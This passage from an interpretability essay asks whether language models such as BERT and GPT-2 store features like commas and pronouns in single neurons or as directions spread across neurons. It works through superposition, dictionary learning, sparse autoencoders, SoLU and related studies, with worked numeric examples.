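Very large activations at a token also don't show whether the model depends on that token. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this in GPT-2 by setting all activations at chosen tokens to zero in layer 4. GPT-2 performed well on the study's task when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but badly when only the full stops were zeroed. The paper's proposed explanation is that the remaining tokens diluted the question mark's signal. GPT-2 can therefore depend on what it stores at punctuation, but the experiment removed whole activation vectors,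 so it doesn't identify individual neurons.

There is less evidence about commas. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites a finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues that commas are essential for a model's memory of context, but this finding, too, is about the token rather than a single unit.

Labels from newer models show that confusion with frequency is still a practical problem. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several features under "Punctuations". One responds to commas, full stops and brackets but also to articles and conjunctions, and another to full stops and tokens such as "of" and "Not". According to their descriptions, both mark boundaries between phrases or sentences. But most of these tokens are also very common, so frequency could explain part of the pattern. Testing the features on rare punctuation and on common words in the middle of a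 phrase would help to separate the two explanations.

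## Whether single neurons are the right unit

Most of the researchers discussed so far looked for features in single feed-forward neurons or hidden-state dimensions. Others think a feature is usually a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. If so, BERT could represent commas without a neuron dedicated to them, and a neuron that fires on commas might also contribute to dozens of other features.

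### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed how superposition can spread features over units. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature's direction is its column of W. For three equally common and equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement has the directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose the features are "comma", "pronoun" and "conjunction", with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and b is zero. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

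| What is present | h | Comma, pronoun, conjunction before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pronoun | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Conjunction | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Comma and pronoun | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The values of −0.5 show how much each feature interferes with the other two. ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is present, but when two are present, each comes out at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. A token cannot be both a comma and a pronoun, so the two features could share dimensions with almost no loss.

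Without ReLU, the network would gain nothing from storing the third feature. Each of the six ordered pairs of features would add 0.5² to the error, for a total of 1.5, while ignoring one feature gives an error of only 1. Shrinking the three directions can reduce the error to 1, but no lower.

In this example, the first dimension is high for commas, but the second is positive for pronouns and negative for conjunctions. If we rotated the triangle by 45 degrees, the network would recover the features just as well, and neither dimension would stand for commas. The two dimensions have no activation function of their own, so they resemble BERT's hidden-state dimensions more than its feed-forward neurons.

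Feed-forward neurons can also share features, even though GELU keeps their activations from falling far below zero. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on commas and conjunctions, and a second outputs 1 on pronouns and conjunctions. A later unit can detect commas by subtracting the second from the first, and another can detect conjunctions by checking whether both are active. The two neurons represent three features, and someone looking for a comma neuron would find only one that also fires on conjunctions such as "and".

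Features don't have to share a network's dimensions equally. When Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, the directions formed a pentagon. If they made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. The network stopped representing that feature when they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that more frequent features also tended to be better represented in toy models with 1,000 features. The comma is one of the most frequent tokens in English, so a comma feature is a better candidate for its own neuron than most.

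### A dictionary of directions in BERT

Researchers looked for such directions in BERT itself before most of this theory existed. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, wrote each of BERT-base's hidden states as a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary:

x = Φα + ε

Here x is the 768-number hidden state, each column of Φ is one direction, the entries of α are the amounts of each direction in x, and ε is a small error. These amounts cannot be negative, and a penalty on their sum keeps most of them at zero. Ecco's factorisation summarises one passage with about ten factors, whereas this method can learn more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. The researchers used a single dictionary for all the layers, so they could follow a direction through the model.

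One direction separates "left" as a verb, as in "the church left", from its other uses. In layer 0, the direction's coefficient was no higher for the verb than for the other uses, but by layer 4 the coefficients for the two groups hardly overlapped. A classifier that used only this coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model that the researchers fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. The comparison slightly favors the direction, because its classifier only had to handle one word.

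For other directions, the researchers took the 200 words with the highest coefficients in a layer and counted how many fitted a pattern. Several of the patterns involve punctuation:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement with a conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution with its abbreviation in brackets | 0% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
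| List of nouns | 8.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| American place written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |

Another direction responds to the possessive "'s", and another to relative clauses with "which" or "who". None of the patterns in the paper's main tables is simply "comma" or "personal pronoun". This is only weak evidence that BERT lacks such directions, because the researchers chose which ones to describe. They also gave common words less weight when updating the dictionary, to keep words like "the" from dominating it, and this would reduce the influence of commas too.

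Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that even a random direction in BERT usually has top examples with something in common, which weakens the evidence from lists of top words. A test with edited sentences is more convincing. One direction seemed to respond to several adjectives in a row, as in "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Its coefficient was 9.5 in the original sentence and 9.2 when Yun and colleagues substituted other enthusiastic adjectives. It was 8.2 with negative adjectives such as "annoying" and "boring", 6.2 with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic", and 0 in an unrelated sentence. Their label, "consecutive adjective", is roughly right but incomplete, because the direction seems to respond more strongly when the adjectives express a judgement, whether good or bad.

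Yun and colleagues state that individual dimensions of BERT's hidden states have no clear meaning. They support this with graphs of how strongly some dimensions respond in each layer. They did not have people rate dimensions and directions without knowing which was which, and they did not examine feed-forward neurons.

### Clusters of words

A second group looked at which words have similar hidden states, which avoided choosing between neurons and directions. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran 250,000 news sentences through BERT-base and kept about 210,000 word occurrences. For each layer, they merged similar occurrences step by step until 1,000 clusters remained, much as the redundancy study had merged dimensions.

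Three annotators reviewed 279 clusters from the final layer, with the surrounding sentences in view, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many clusters were much narrower than a part of speech. One contained decimal numbers used in percentages, and its nearest neighbour contained decimal numbers used for amounts of money. Of the 174 labels the annotators used, 152 concerned meaning and only one, for words at the start of a sentence, concerned syntax.

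Commas and pronouns had almost no chance of forming a cluster, because the researchers saved memory by discarding closed-class words and any token that occurred more than ten times. The closest label to punctuation is "dots", which probably covers unusual strings of dots, since the ordinary full stop is too common to have passed the filter.

Even among the remaining words, parts of speech explained only some of the clusters. Of the 1,000 final-layer clusters, 30% matched a tag, meaning that at least 90% of the words in the cluster had that tag. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad ones, the share rose to 50%. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports 87% for BERT's last layer. That figure is hard to compare with the 30%, since fine-tuning a model to predict tags, or clustering a different selection of words, could raise the share considerably.

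The clusters show that similar words in similar contexts lie close together in BERT's hidden states, but not how BERT represents what those words share. A cluster of percentages could result from one dimension that has high values for percentages or from small differences across all 768 dimensions.

Dalvi and colleagues also used their clusters to search for specialised dimensions. With an elastic-net probe, they needed 19 dimensions to identify names common among Muslims and 74 to identify people's names in general. They take this to suggest that some dimensions specialise in very specific categories. But the two tasks used different data, and the narrower task may have been easier because the probe only had to separate the names from an equal number of other words.

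### Sparse autoencoders

Yun's method has to solve a small optimisation problem for every hidden state. A sparse autoencoder does a similar job faster by training a small network to calculate the coefficients directly. For a vector of activations a, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

The list f has one entry for each learned feature, usually many more than a has entries. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, which training usually holds at a length of 1. Training minimises

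‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction of a. The second penalises the total activation of the features, so only a few are active at any token.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. They concluded that these features, which are weighted combinations of neurons, are better units of analysis than the neurons themselves. A single neuron in one small language model, for example, was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

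The result supports the direction view for feed-forward neurons, which the studies of BERT's hidden states could not do. But a one-layer model has no later layers to process its features, and it may divide them among its neurons differently than a 12-layer BERT does.

Features from autoencoders can also be hard to trace through a model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each of which applies its own activation function. Tracing how the model computes a feature can therefore involve most of the layer, even if the feature is easy to describe.

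The penalty on f can also produce features that are not separate in the model. Suppose a model represents "comma" and "sports report" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. At a comma in a sports report, an autoencoder with one feature for each has a total activation of 2. If it instead has a feature for commas in sports reports, pointing halfway between the two, that feature alone gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature if such commas are common enough, even though the model uses only the two general directions.

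### Changing the activation function

Instead of searching for directions after training, researchers can try to build a model whose features align with its neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function they call SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

GELU acts on each neuron separately, but softmax depends on all the neurons in the layer. It raises e to the power of each weighted sum and divides each result by the total, so large values suppress small ones. If a feature is concentrated in one of four neurons, with sums of (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and the feature keeps nearly all its strength. If the same amount of signal is spread out as (2, 2, 2, 2), SoLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the feature loses three-quarters of its strength.

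People then looked at neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. They quickly found a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron for 35% of neurons in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. The experiment did not test how often these hypotheses were right.

SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, but this may have reintroduced superposition. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the values and divides by their spread, so (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0, 0) both become (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that SoLU has shrunk can therefore return to full size before the next layer uses it. The researchers read the activations before this step, so they would see only the shrunken feature and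 could easily overlook it.

"Softmax Linear Units" reports theoretical and experimental evidence that SoLU hides some features in this way, but argues that it is still worthwhile because people can understand more of the neurons. SoLU models performed much worse without normalisation, which also supports the superposition hypothesis. If models had no use for spreading features over neurons, discouraging it should not have hurt performance so much.

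BERT uses GELU, so 35% is the more relevant figure, although it comes from models that generate text. It suggests that interpretable neurons are common enough for someone to come across a comma neuron, but that most neurons have no obvious label.

### The case for neurons

A neuron's key, its row of W1, is a direction in the hidden state, so features can be directions and some of those directions may still belong to neurons. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, tested whether the keys are better directions than others in GPT-2 medium. For each linguistic property, he took 5,000 tokens that had it and 5,000 that did not, and looked for the single direction that best separated the two groups.

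The keys identified most properties more accurately than the hidden-state dimensions did. The best key in layer 1 detected whether a token had already appeared in the text with 94% accuracy from the hidden state after attention, while the best hidden-state dimension reached 61%. Guessing would give 50%. Other differences were small. For example, at the same point in the model, the best key identified the third-to-last token of a sentence with 61% accuracy and the best dimension with 59%.

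GPT-2 medium has four times as many keys as hidden-state dimensions, so the keys had more chances to match each property, though luck could hardly explain a gap of 33 points. A larger problem for the argument about activation functions is that the neurons' values, their columns of W2, also reached 94% in the first comparison, even though no activation function acts on them directly. Kearney suggests that the values did well partly because many of them point in nearly the same direction as a key in the same layer, or in nearly the opposite direction.

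A neuron erases the information it detects if its value vector points against its key vector, and strengthens that information if the two point the same way. Kearney found both kinds in GPT-2 medium. A comma neuron might therefore remove the comma's identity from the hidden state, like the OPT neurons that suppress the words they detect. The representation it removes could still be a direction that doesn't match any single hidden-state dimension. Kearney measured the directions before the activation function and did not test punctuation or pronouns. He also balanced the word identities in his samples where possible, which would be impossible for the property of being a comma, because every comma has it and no other token does.

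More recent work suggests that researchers do not need autoencoders to find small circuits, the sets of connected units through which a model performs a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, meaning that tracing a model's behaviour through neurons requires no more units than tracing it through features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar claim about interpretability in its title.

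This weakens a practical argument for autoencoders, but the neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. A model might choose between "he" and "she" through 50 neurons that each also respond to unrelated things in other texts, and the circuit would be just as small. The findings of Arora and colleagues therefore give more direct support for using neurons to explain particular behaviours than for labels such as "pronoun neuron", which are meant to describe a neuron in all texts.

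Another way to get clearer neurons is to limit their connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained to keep most weights at exactly zero. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser makes the models less capable. A reply, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but gave four lines of evidence that the circuits can misrepresent how the full model works. One of the reply's three test tasks was pronoun matching. Even if the method works, it shows that researchers can train a model to have clear neurons, and BERT's developers did not train it that way.

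### Two views of a comma feature

Directions can be as hard to label as neurons. One example is feature 55 of the 24,576 in a sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden state that enters layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia lists four labels for it, all written by language models. One is for punctuation, particularly commas. Two are for commas in sports news or similar contexts, and the last is for sports terms and does not mention commas.

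The feature is active on 0.539% of tokens. If commas make up 5% of a text, it can fire on at most 11% of them, so it cannot be a general comma detector. It makes "whilst", "organising", "apologise" and "recognise" more likely, and "center", "favors", "Utah" and "Louisiana" less likely. The feature may therefore respond to commas in British text, a possibility none of the labels covers. The sports labels may reflect the large amount of football reporting in British text.

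We can separate these explanations with four kinds of text:

| Comma in | Any comma | Comma in sports news | Comma in British text |
|---|---|---|---|
| British football report | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| American baseball report | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| British recipe | Fires | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| American recipe | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

If the feature fires only in British football reports, it may be a product of the autoencoder's penalty, which favours giving common combinations their own features. Researchers would then have to check whether GPT-2 processes these commas differently. For example, they could remove the feature's direction from the hidden state and compare the effect with that of removing a general comma direction and a general British one.

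The two views imply different results for BERT's feed-forward neurons. If features align with neurons, the best single neuron should detect commas almost as well as any combination, and setting it to zero should have most of the effect of removing the comma signal from the whole layer. If features are spread across neurons, the neurons that best detect commas should also fire on other things, a combination should detect commas much better than any one of them, and removing any one neuron should change little. But a small effect could also mean that BERT has duplicates of that neuron.

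Commas are also a poor test of whether single neurons are the right unit, because some combination of neurons would probably detect them perfectly even in an untrained model. A neuron that responds only to commas would not refute superposition, because Elhage and colleagues expect that especially important features might get their own neurons while most features share neurons.

A rarer feature that depends on context, such as "comma before a relative clause", would be a more informative test. Researchers could compare the best single neuron for it with the best autoencoder feature and with an equal number of random combinations, using texts that were not used to select any of them. If single neurons did as well as autoencoder features on dozens of such distinctions, that would be much stronger evidence for neurons as the right unit than a single comma neuron is.
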